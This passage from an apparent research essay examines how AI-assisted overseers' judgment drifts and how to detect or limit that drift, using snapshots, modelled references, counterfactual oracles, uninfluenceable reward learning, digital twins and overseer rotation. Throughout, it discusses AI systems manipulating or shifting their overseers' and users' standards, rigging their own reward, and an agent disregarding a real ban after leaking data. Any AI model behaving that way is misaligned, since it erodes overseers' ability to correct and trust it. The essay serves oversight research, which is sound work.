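When temperatures rise steadily, the gap between the current temperature and a baseline that lags behind it stays the same, while the distance from a fixed starting point keeps growing. At 0.05 degrees a year and a lag of four years (invented figures), the noticeable warming is always 0.2 degrees, but the total after 80 years is 4 degrees. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections. Warming over the century was very large relative to 1981–2010 but only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, against which an average of 26% of years would seem cooler than expected.

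### Changes in how common bad cases are

The mix of cases can also shift an overseer's standard, even if no AI output is meant to persuade anyone. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching.

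At first, each category made up a third of the proposals, and the mix stayed constant for half of the students. For the others, the unethical share fell in steps to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals than they had been at the start. The students with a constant mix did not change. The researchers use the term prevalence-induced concept change for people's tendency to widen a category when clear examples of it become rare.

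In simpler experiments, where people judged whether dots were blue or purple, the effect appeared even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer or asked them to judge consistently. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent people reduced the effect but did not remove it. The researchers did not test these countermeasures on the ethics task.

Suppose overseers reject all clearly bad outputs, 40% of borderline ones and no good ones (all figures here are invented). If each type makes up a third of the outputs, they reject 47% overall. A better model then produces only 4% bad outputs, with the rest split equally between borderline and good. The overseers would reject 23% of these outputs by their old standard. If they now reject 60% of borderline outputs, they reject 33% overall, and the developer will underestimate how much the model has improved.

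Gilbert, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that such a change sometimes makes perfect sense, as for a doctor in an emergency room (*Harvard researchers may have answer to why you're never satisfied*, 2018). On a quiet night, the doctor can treat injuries that would have to wait on a busy one. Overseers who pick the worst outputs for further study can likewise adjust their standard to what they see, but those who decide whether an AI agent may delete a database need a fixed standard.

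The opposite change, in which clearly harmful outputs become more common, would be more dangerous because overseers might start to let borderline ones through. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less likely to call ambiguous dots blue. But that experiment had only 22 participants, and nobody repeated it with the research proposals.

### The effect of feedback

People in these experiments never found out whether their answers were right. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people without feedback again called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When the same people learned after each answer whether it was correct, they called fewer dots blue and so missed more of the dots that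 really were blue.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become more reluctant to answer "yes".

Such reluctance is common when people search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications and found a large effect, and a larger one when people got feedback after every answer. Smaller studies tended to report more extreme results, so the published figures may be too high.

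The widening of categories seems weaker in realistic tasks. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers judged images of skin lesions, and without feedback the effect was so weak that it could have been chance. Caruso and colleagues report a similar result from research on identifying cancerous blood cells. Without feedback, neither experts nor novices shifted significantly, though feedback made both groups more reluctant to report rare cells. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, also doubt that the widening is universal, partly because it seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

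An organisation therefore can't assume that overseers will become stricter when bad outputs become rare. Overseers who quickly learn the result of each decision may well miss more of the bad outputs that remain.

Adding known bad outputs to the ordinary work would keep the mix constant, but it takes many. If only 4 of every 100 real outputs are bad, restoring the share to a third means adding 44 bad ones to each 100. A short practice session might take less work. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a brief block with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. Neither method appears to have been tried on AI overseers.

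If overseers in a snapshot audit judge all the old cases in one sitting, with the old proportion of bad ones, they may temporarily return to their old standard, and the audit will miss the drift. This is another reason to scatter old cases through ordinary work. If a reference group reviews human work with a constant share of bad cases, its standards should hold, and the comparison will reveal the overseers' shift. If bad cases have become rarer in the reference group's work too, both groups may drift alike.

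### Steps too small to trigger an alarm

Tolerance can also grow one step at a time. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent asks for permission to delete temporary files, and the reviewers agree. Months later it asks to delete old logs, then unused accounts, and eventually customer records that nobody has opened for a year. The reviewers compare each request with the last one they approved and see little difference, although they would have refused the final request at the start.

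Sudden changes can also affect people's judgment. In one of Levari and colleagues' dot experiments, participants widened the category "blue" about as much after a sudden drop in blue dots as after a gradual one. But a slow change is easier for an auditor to miss.

Suppose a panel's approval rate on a set of test cases rises by 1.5 percentage points every quarter, and an alarm sounds when the rate is more than 2 points above the previous quarter's. The alarm never sounds, but after three years the rate has risen by 18 points. The table shows this invented drift, without noise, against three points of comparison.

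| Quarter | Change since previous quarter | Change since original snapshot | Gap from a reference group that drifts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 18.0 | 0 |

The drift from the original snapshot passes 2 points in the second quarter. Noise would delay detection, but based on the earlier sample-size estimate, a panel of about 32 overseers would probably be enough to detect it within about a year.

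The reference group doesn't help here because its members live in the same changing culture. If they drift by 1.2 points a quarter while the overseers drift by 1.5, the gap after three years is 3.6 points. Subtracting the group's drift removes 14.4 points as background, even if contamination caused part of it. Comparing the overseers with the snapshot still shows the full 18-point shift.

### Drift among the people who read the records

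Old records help only if people take them seriously. In *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, published by Oceana, Pauly complains that many fisheries scientists dismiss information about the past as anecdotal. Managers could just as easily dismiss an inconvenient snapshot by saying the overseers were inexperienced when they made it.

Written rules are an especially weak point of comparison, because their meaning can change while the text stays the same. Levari and colleagues note that a 1960 dictionary defined "aggression" as an unprovoked attack or invasion, while people now also apply the word to making too little eye contact. A reviewer who follows an old rule against aggressive replies may believe that nothing has changed and still reject far more than the people who wrote the rule intended. A set of specific cases with their original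 verdicts makes such a change visible, because when the reviewer judges those cases again, the new verdicts will no longer match.

But auditors have to retire cases that new facts or products have made outdated, and if the auditors have drifted too, they may also retire some because the old verdict now looks wrong to them. Suppose a panel has shifted towards approval by a net 72 cases in a set of 400, or 18 points. If the auditors remove 60 cases that the panel once rejected and now approves, the remaining 340 show a net shift of only 12 cases, or 3.5 points.

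An organisation can limit this problem by writing the rules for retiring cases at the same time as it makes the snapshot. The people who apply the rules should not see the old or new verdicts, and the audit should report results with and without the retired cases. Those people may still read the rules differently from the people who wrote them, but a large difference between the two results would show that the audit depends heavily on their choices.

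### Cultural drift and moral progress

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that whole societies have a similar problem. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines a talk he gave in 2024. Hanson thinks selection between species does more to produce useful adaptations than selection within a species, and that the same is true of cultures. In the past, many separate cultures competed, and famine and war weeded out those with harmful norms. Over the last few centuries, the number of cultures has fallen sharply, famine and war have become rarer, and most change now happens within the few cultures that remain.

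On this view, norms can change quickly with little to correct them when they go wrong. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, adds that reason is not the main driver of these changes. If Hanson is right, people can't check their norms against their neighbours' norms, which have drifted in the same direction.

A reader commenting on *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, a post on Hanson's blog, asks whether we would be better off if our culture had been frozen in 1500. Most people of that time would have been horrified to see women voting and owning land. Measured against a fixed anchor from 1500, those changes would correctly count as drift, but few people today would want to reverse them.

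The philosopher Michael Huemer goes further and argues that the spread of liberal values, such as respect for individual dignity and opposition to needless violence, is hard to explain unless people have been discovering moral truths. A speaker in the dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) says that moral change may instead be a side effect of growing wealth, just as rich people gave up ornate clothing once everyone could afford it, even though plain clothing is not objectively correct. *Moral Teleology*, a book on moral progress, argues that cultural evolution, with the right institutions, consistently pushes societies towards moral improvement, without people having to discover moral truths one by one.

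Hanson and the reader disagree partly because Hanson judges norms by whether they help a culture survive and grow, while the reader judges them by whether they are right. Giving women the vote could be a moral advance whatever its effect on a culture's growth, so examples of moral progress don't refute Hanson's worry about survival. But they do count against treating every departure from an old standard as damage.

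The same applies to a panel that approved jokes about disabled people five years ago and now rejects them. Whether the panel has improved depends on why it changed, which neither a snapshot nor a reference group measures.

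## Predicting what an unexposed overseer would have said

Once everyone in an organisation works with AI, nobody is left to serve as a reference group, and an old snapshot of overseers' judgments contains no verdicts on new kinds of work. A modelled reference instead predicts what an unexposed overseer would have said. The prediction can come from simulating how people's preferences would have developed without the AI, or from a model of one person's past answers. Some researchers have also designed AI systems that would aim for the verdict people would have given without the systems' influence. Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on people who oversee AI.

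### Natural preference shifts

A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos in a feed, can get more clicks by changing people's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict such changes before a company releases the system. The researchers train a model on records of what people saw and chose, so that it learns to infer their preferences and how those preferences change. They can then simulate how the same people would respond to a recommender that nobody has used yet.

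They compare the predicted changes with natural preference shifts, which they define as the changes that would occur if the recommender picked items at random. These are an estimate of background drift. The recommender then has to maximise:

E[ *r*(*u*) + *a* × *r*(*u*₀) + *b* × *r*(*u*ₙ) ]

Here *r* is the value of the items a user picks, judged by the user's current preferences (*u*), their initial preferences (*u*₀) or the preferences they would have by now if recommendations had been random (*u*ₙ). E is the expected value, and *a* and *b* set the strength of the penalty. A recommender that changes people's tastes to suit its content scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

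Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew, and gave the three terms equal weight.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

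Without the penalty, the long-term system changed users so much that their choices had negative value by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-term system also shifted users' tastes, so an AI can cause drift without planning ahead.

Those figures come from training with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. A company would have only a learned model of its users. Training with the learned model worked almost as well, but the model's estimates were inaccurate for the harmful system. The estimated sum of the three scores for the long-term recommender without a penalty was 7.2, when the true sum was 3.4. For the one with a penalty, the estimate was 15.2 and the true sum was 15.5. The estimates ranked the two systems correctly, but an auditor using them to measure the size of the drift would have made the larger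 error on the system that caused more drift.

An AI developer could borrow the idea by rewarding answers that overseers would have approved by their January standards as well as their present ones. Random selection is a poor baseline for this, though, because an overseer who reads randomly chosen AI answers is still reading AI answers. The "natural" drift would therefore include some induced drift. The penalty would also discourage an AI from teaching overseers anything they would not have learned anyway. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they note that real people's preferences change in more complex ways than their simulated users' do.

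### Counterfactual oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. If it earns a reward for accurate predictions, it can also earn one by influencing the people who read them so that the predictions come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. Someone asks about a quantity *F* that can be measured later, such as a company's profit.
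2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*. With a small probability, the system hides this answer from everyone, which is called an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value and scores the answer, for example by −(*F* − *o*)².
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle scores best by answering *o* = E(*F* | erasure), the expected value of *F* if nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts affected the profits, so a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be without its influence.

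An organisation could use a similar method to measure how much AI help affects overseers. It could withhold the AI's summary in a random sample of cases (say, 5%), train a model to predict the resulting verdicts, and compare its predictions with the verdicts in the remaining cases. But the overseers who judge the sample have already read thousands of summaries. The model would therefore predict what exposed overseers say without help, and the comparison would miss lasting drift.

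Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a similar leak. If an oracle's answer is erased and people then ask a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which they have read the second's answer. To predict the verdicts of a wholly unexposed overseer, a model would need some verdicts from people who had read no AI output, so the method still needs a reference group, though perhaps a smaller one.

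*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the AI's internal model of the world, so nobody has to withhold real answers. The result depends on how accurately that model represents people who have not read the answers.

### Reward learning that an AI cannot influence

An AI that learns its goals from people while it acts can steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine is worth 1. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", they can choose their career by choosing whom to ask. The researchers call this kind of learning riggable.

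If both parents are sure to give the same answer, the child's choice makes no difference, and the learning is uninfluenceable:

P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

The sum covers every possible world. Each world determines how likely each goal is to be the right one, so the AI can use its experience only to work out which world it is in.

A weaker condition requires only that the AI can't change the average result. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show why this is not enough. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals of the two sides. "White wins" is still the goal half of the time, but the AI now always has to lose, which is much easier. Overseers' verdicts can reverse in a similar way while their approval rate stays steady.

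Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an AI's goal is whatever is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now, it has a reason to write the note itself. Changing the goal to what people would have written had they never switched the AI on removes that reason.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) presents this idea as a causal diagram with two copies of the world. The AI chooses its actions freely in the first copy, while in the second it follows a fixed policy that its designers consider safe, and people there decide what to reward. The AI is then rewarded in the first copy by the standards that people would have set in the second. No arrow leads from its actions in the first copy to those standards, so it gains nothing by manipulating anyone. *Modeling AGI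 Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses the same kind of diagram for the counterfactual oracle.

The standards in the second copy are a modelled reference that depends on the policy the designers choose. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, the fixed policy was to go straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct even when the father disagreed. For overseers, the fixed policy might be to show them no AI outputs, or only outputs from last year's model. These two policies could lead to different standards, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right.

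Everitt and colleagues also point out that such an AI may ignore real corrections. Suppose reviewers discover that an AI agent leaks customer data and forbid it. If the agent had followed the safe policy, there would have been no leak to discover and no ban, so it might disregard the real ban. Even if the method works perfectly, it only removes the AI's incentive to manipulate people, and overseers' judgment can still drift by accident as they read its outputs.

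### Models of individual people

These designs are of little use unless somebody can predict what people would have said, which researchers now try to do with large language models. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each. A language model then used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire.

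According to the November 2026 version of the study, the predictions matched 69.4% of the participants' answers. When participants answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, so the model's accuracy was 87% of their own consistency. Adding other survey answers to the interviews raised the raw match rate to 72.8%. A model that the researchers had also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

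Comparing the models with people's own consistency makes the models look better than they are. Even a model that knew only demographic facts, such as age and sex, matched 60.4% of the answers, which is 76% of the human figure. A model could also score above 100%. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time will match their own earlier answer only 79% of the time, but a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 88% of the time.

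Interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of economic choices with real money at stake. An overseer's decision to approve an agent's action also has consequences, so it may be harder to predict than the overseer's attitudes. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview seems to give a sense of a person's attitudes but comes nowhere near capturing the whole person.

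Larger tests on new questions have been less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used language models to imitate people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then asked both the people and their "digital twins" new questions in 19 studies. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins predicted which people would give higher or lower answers to the same question.

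| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all the accuracy came from general patterns the language model had learned about how people answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires, where many models' answers stayed close to the population average or to the models' own priors.

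The twins' averages were not very accurate either, typically missing the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. For a panel that approves 60% of cases, an error of that size would be about 17 percentage points, far more than the five-point drift in the earlier examples. A constant error would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but the error may well change when the cases change.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, ask how much such predictions can reduce the number of human answers needed. They use a small human sample to correct the model's average error. Suppose a model predicts that unexposed people would approve 64% of 10,000 cases (all figures are invented). On 200 of those cases, it predicts 63% approval, but real unexposed people approve 59%. Subtracting this four-point error from 64% gives a corrected estimate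 of 60%.

Predictions that correlate with human answers at *r* can reduce the number of human answers needed by at most a share *r*². Peng and colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.20, at which an audit that needed 100 unexposed people would still need at least 96. At 0.70, it would need at least 51. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies, the twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer information did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed.

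### Dai and Christiano on compromised people

A model of a person could also serve as an alarm. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano debated this in the comments on Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a story in which automated systems screen people's messages and warn them about the messages' intended effects. Dai asked how such a system would recognise an attacker whose AI tries to convert someone to an ideology through ordinary-looking conversations, perhaps over a long time.

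Dai suggested that Christiano's AI could model what an uncompromised Dai might naturally say, and treat anything unlikely as a sign that someone had manipulated Dai. Dai then objected that people also change their minds for good reasons, so the model would have to predict those changes too. An AI might warn its own user that voicing an unexpected moral view would raise the user's risk of being blocked by such filters. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people thought. If the early models were bad, people might be unable to fix them, because a sincere proposal to improve a filter would look like an attack on it.

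Christiano suggested judging the effects of a message instead of modeling its sender. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one most likely to mislead, an equally capable defender can predict the same effect. The defender can then explain why a claim is false, or discount the opinion a person forms after reading the message. For example, if a message would raise anyone's rating of a policy by ten points whether or not the policy is good, an AI that predicts this can subtract the ten points.

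Dai replied that the attack might rest on a philosophical error that neither the person nor the AI could detect. Christiano then considered an attacker who thinks of several things a sincere person might say and always picks the most persuasive. The defender could not identify any single message as manipulative, but would notice over time that the errors all pushed in the same direction.

A calculation with invented figures partly supports this. Suppose each message from a sincere person shifts the reader towards or away from a conclusion, with a mean shift of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who sends the most persuasive of five such messages shifts the reader towards the conclusion by 1.16 on average. About one sincere message in eight shifts the reader at least that far, so a single message is weak evidence of an attack. But after 20 messages, the attacker has shifted the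 reader by about 23, while a sincere person's total would rarely exceed 9.

But the calculation assumes that sincere messages average zero. If the conclusion is correct, sincere people may have good arguments that also move the reader by 1.16 each time, and their sequence of messages then looks the same as an attacker's. Christiano acknowledged this difficulty. The defender sees only the message the attacker chose, and can't tell whether it is suspiciously persuasive or just right. To tell the difference, the defender needs to know what a sincere person would have said, which is what Dai's model was supposed to predict. Christiano agreed that the two proposals become similar in this kind of case.

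Christiano's argument also depends on the defender being as capable as the attacker. An organisation that checks a new AI with an older or cheaper model doesn't meet that condition.

Dai's objection is strongest against a filter that blocks messages. An audit in which a person only reads the unusual verdicts and the reasons for them would slow moral change much less. But overseers who know that an unexpected verdict leads to an investigation have a reason to give the verdict the model predicts. The audit would then find little drift because overseers were matching the predictions instead of reporting their own judgment. Keeping the predictions secret and separate from decisions about pay would reduce this pressure.

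### New cases, new reasons and the choice of model

A model's predictions tend to get worse as cases become less like its training data. A model trained on verdicts about short answers will still produce a prediction about an AI agent's purchase, and the prediction may give no sign that it is a guess. When an overseer disagrees with it, the cause may be drift or a bad prediction. Testing the model on old verdicts kept out of its training measures its error only on old kinds of cases. For new kinds, the auditor needs fresh verdicts from unexposed people who resemble the overseers, because Wang and colleagues warn that a correction from one population may not hold for another.

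A model of an overseer's past judgment also leaves out any reasons the overseer has learned since. An overseer who rejects a medical summary because of a trial published last week will be right to depart from the prediction. People who judge an old case again can at least read the trial and say whether it changes their view. An auditor can add the trial to the model's input, but the model must then predict how the overseer would respond to new evidence. Peng and colleagues list excessive rationality among the ways twins distort human behaviour, and Park and colleagues' methods did not reduce it in economic games. The predicted response may therefore be closer to an AI's reasoning than to the overseer's.

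Prediction errors become a serious problem when the predictions come from the system under audit or a closely related model, because they can hide drift towards the AI. Suppose an overseer would have approved 60% of cases without exposure, the AI would approve 80%, and the model predicts 70% for the overseer (invented figures). If exposure raises the overseer's approval rate to 68%, the audit will report that they are slightly stricter than predicted, even though they have moved eight percentage points towards the AI.

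Using another developer's model and fixing its version before the audit begins reduces this risk. The two models may still share some biases, since developers train on much of the same public text. A simple statistical model of one person's verdicts adds no AI opinions, but it is imprecise, as Boerstler and colleagues' test with an artificial decision-maker showed.

Because these predictions are so uncertain, an organisation can use a modelled reference to choose which cases a few unexposed people should judge, and base its conclusions on those people's verdicts. The auditor should also pick some cases at random, because a model that shares the overseers' bias won't flag the cases where both are wrong.

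## Rotating overseers to limit cumulative influence

Reference groups, snapshots and modelled references can show that overseers' judgment has drifted, but they don't prevent drift. Rotation could prevent some of it, because a fixed term limits each person's exposure and interrupts relationships, such as the trust a reviewer builds in a system over years of working with it. Rotation also regularly brings in newcomers, whose judgments an organisation can compare with those of longer-serving staff.

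Nobody appears to have tested rotation on AI overseers. The evidence comes from bribery experiments and from institutions that rotate auditors and inspectors.

### How much influence a fixed term prevents

Suppose AI can shift an overseer's approval rate by at most *S* percentage points, and the shift builds up quickly at first and then more slowly. A simple formula for the shift after *t* months is:

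shift = *S*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

Here *τ* (tau) sets the pace. After *τ* months, the shift has reached about 63% of its maximum. If overseers start at regular intervals and each serves a term of *T* months, the average shift among those serving at any time is:

average shift = *S*[1 − (*τ*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*τ*))]

If *S* = 10 points and *τ* = 12 months (both figures are invented), the average is 2.1 points under six-month terms and 5.7 points under two-year terms. The table compares these results with two less favourable cases.

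| Length of term | Unexposed recruits, *τ* = 12 months | Recruits who arrive with a 5-point shift, *τ* = 12 months | Unexposed recruits, *τ* = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| 1 year | 3.7 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 2 years | 5.7 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 5 years | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

Rotation can't remove a shift in judgment that recruits bring from using AI at home or in earlier jobs. If they arrive with a shift of 5 points, six-month terms leave an average shift of 6.1 points, which is worse than two-year terms with unexposed recruits.

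Rotation also achieves little if the influence comes early, as it did in Vicente and Matute's experiments. With a *τ* of one month, cutting terms from two years to six months reduces the average shift only from 9.6 to 8.3 points. Before choosing a term, an organisation should find out how fast new overseers change, for example by testing them after a week, a month and six months.

Short terms also require more recruits. Filling ten posts takes 20 people a year with six-month terms but only five with two-year terms. Former overseers could fill some of the posts, but their judgment may still be partly shifted from their earlier term.

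### Bribery experiments

Governments rotate officials mainly to prevent bribery. The German federal government ordered rotation in sensitive posts in 1998, when there was no clear evidence that it worked. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea at the University of Bonn, mostly on students. Participants played 30 rounds of a game in pairs:

1. One player, in the role of a firm, could pay a fee of 2 talers (the game's currency) to offer the other player, an official, between 1 and 9 talers.
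2. An official who accepted received three times the amount. There was then a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out.
3. The official chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30. A manipulated decision also cost each of the 16 other participants 3 talers.

In an earlier bribery experiment, 18 pairs had stayed together for all 30 rounds of a game whose instructions never mentioned bribery. Abbink had 54 new people play the same game but drew new pairs at random each round, so nobody knew whom they were playing. The average offer fell from 2.93 to 1.65 talers, and the share of rounds with a manipulated decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%.

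When new pairs were drawn, officials were about as likely to reject a bribe as in fixed pairs, but firms offered less, and officials who received an offer did what the firm wanted less often. In a fixed pair, an official could expect the firm to reward a favour with another bribe in the next round. Drawing new pairs removed that incentive.

Later experiments also found less corruption under rotation, though not always for the same reason. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to return a stranger's favour, and German players acting as firms bribed strangers less often. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer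 of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

Abbink's design is closer to randomly assigning a reviewer to each case than to replacing staff every few years. An organisation could easily do this with its existing overseers. Random assignment would help where an AI agent, or the person running it, could otherwise learn which reviewers are lenient and send requests to them. But it would not reduce anyone's total exposure to AI, and Abbink's experiment did not measure how much extra training longer-term rotation requires or how much expertise is lost.

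### Rotation of auditors

Auditors who check the same company's accounts for years may become too close to its managers. CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, calls this the familiarity threat. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit has to hand it over after five years, according to Chicago Booth's *2017 - 18 Year in Review*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change the whole audit firm. The limit is ten years, according to FM Magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014), but companies can extend it to 20 by inviting competing bids, or to 24 if more than one firm carries out the audit.

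The American results are unfavourable to rotation. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, uses confidential regulatory data from 2008 to 2014. CPA Practice Advisor puts the sample at 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms, with 2,385 mandatory changes of partner. On average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's term, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. The data can't easily show whether quality would have fallen in an eighth or tenth year, because the rule required partners to leave before then.

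Kuang, Li and colleagues, in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, also found no material improvement. Their only statistically significant result, which they describe as limited, was that accounts were more likely to contain a serious misstatement after a mandatory change of partner, particularly when the audit firm was itself fairly new to the client. A newcomer may do more harm when few colleagues know the work.

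Gipper and colleagues also found that audit hours rose and fees fell after a mandatory change of partner. Both trends reversed later in the partner's term. An earlier version of the research, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found that early changes of partner and switches of audit firm were more disruptive than scheduled rotations. This favours terms announced in advance over removing overseers suddenly when somebody suspects drift.

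### Term limits for nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long they can stay at one site, so that they don't lose their objectivity. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) gives the early history of the limit, and a report by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) covers the later changes.

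| Start | Limit | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Early years of the programme | 3 years | Fear that frequent contact with plant staff would affect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Loss of experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| 1997 | 7 years | Savings on relocation |
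| 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts |

The agency made every extension because of costs or staff shortages, not because of evidence that inspectors stay objective longer than it had thought. Callan credits the five-year limit with helping to preserve objectivity, but cites only past experience, not measurements.

The losses are better documented. In 1983, government auditors found that inspectors typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant, which leaves one or two years at full proficiency in a three-year tour. Callan reports that the share of resident inspectors leaving the programme each year rose from 11.0% in 1994 to 22.3% in 1997. By late 1997, junior inspectors had spent an average of 1.36 years at their current site and senior inspectors 2.13 years. The average would have been 2.5 years if everyone had served a full five years and started at regular intervals, so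 many inspectors were evidently leaving long before they reached the limit.

Commissioner Christopher Hanson voted for the ten-year limit because having to move home at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). According to the Inspector General's office, the agency's staff argued that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. The decision calls for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not of how it affects objectivity (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2025).

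AI overseers would rarely have to relocate, so rotation should be less of a burden on them. The time needed to learn the work may be a bigger obstacle. If a reviewer needs three months to become proficient (an invented figure), learning takes up half of a six-month term but only an eighth of a two-year one.

### Influence that passes from one overseer to the next

Rotation can disrupt bribery by breaking the relationship a bribe depends on, but an AI can influence reviewers without a relationship, because its summaries can persuade a newcomer in the same way they persuaded their predecessor. The closest parallel to bribery would be an AI that remembers each reviewer and adapts its arguments to them. Rotation would interrupt that unless the AI kept what it had learned about persuading reviewers in general.

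Departing staff can also pass their shifted judgment on to their replacements. According to CFO Dive, Gipper attributes the small effect of partner rotation partly to incoming partners shadowing outgoing ones before the handover. The NRC (2026) normally plans for a new resident inspector to overlap with the departing one for about three months. The overlap preserves expertise, but the newcomer can also pick up the predecessor's blind spots, much as later players in Brinkmann and colleagues' game learned the machines' strategy from earlier players.

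In the model above, suppose each newcomer adopts half the shift their predecessor had at the end of a six-month term. After a few generations, newcomers start with a shift of 2.8 points and leave with 5.6. The average shift is 4.4 points, about twice what it would be if they all started with no shift.

An organisation could instead train newcomers on worked examples that predate the overseers' exposure to AI, keeping these separate from the cases it uses in audits. This removes one way the AI's influence could reach newcomers, but old examples are little help with new kinds of AI output. If newcomers ask an AI to explain what the examples don't cover, they get more exposure in their first weeks, when they are least able to judge its explanations.

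Inexperienced overseers may also be easier to persuade. A reviewer who has seen a hundred database failures has reason to doubt an AI's assurance that a deletion is safe, but a newcomer may not. No study appears to have compared how fast the judgment of new and experienced AI overseers changes. If newcomers' judgment changes much faster, shorter terms could increase the average change, because more of the people serving would be in their early months.

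### Comparing newcomers with veterans

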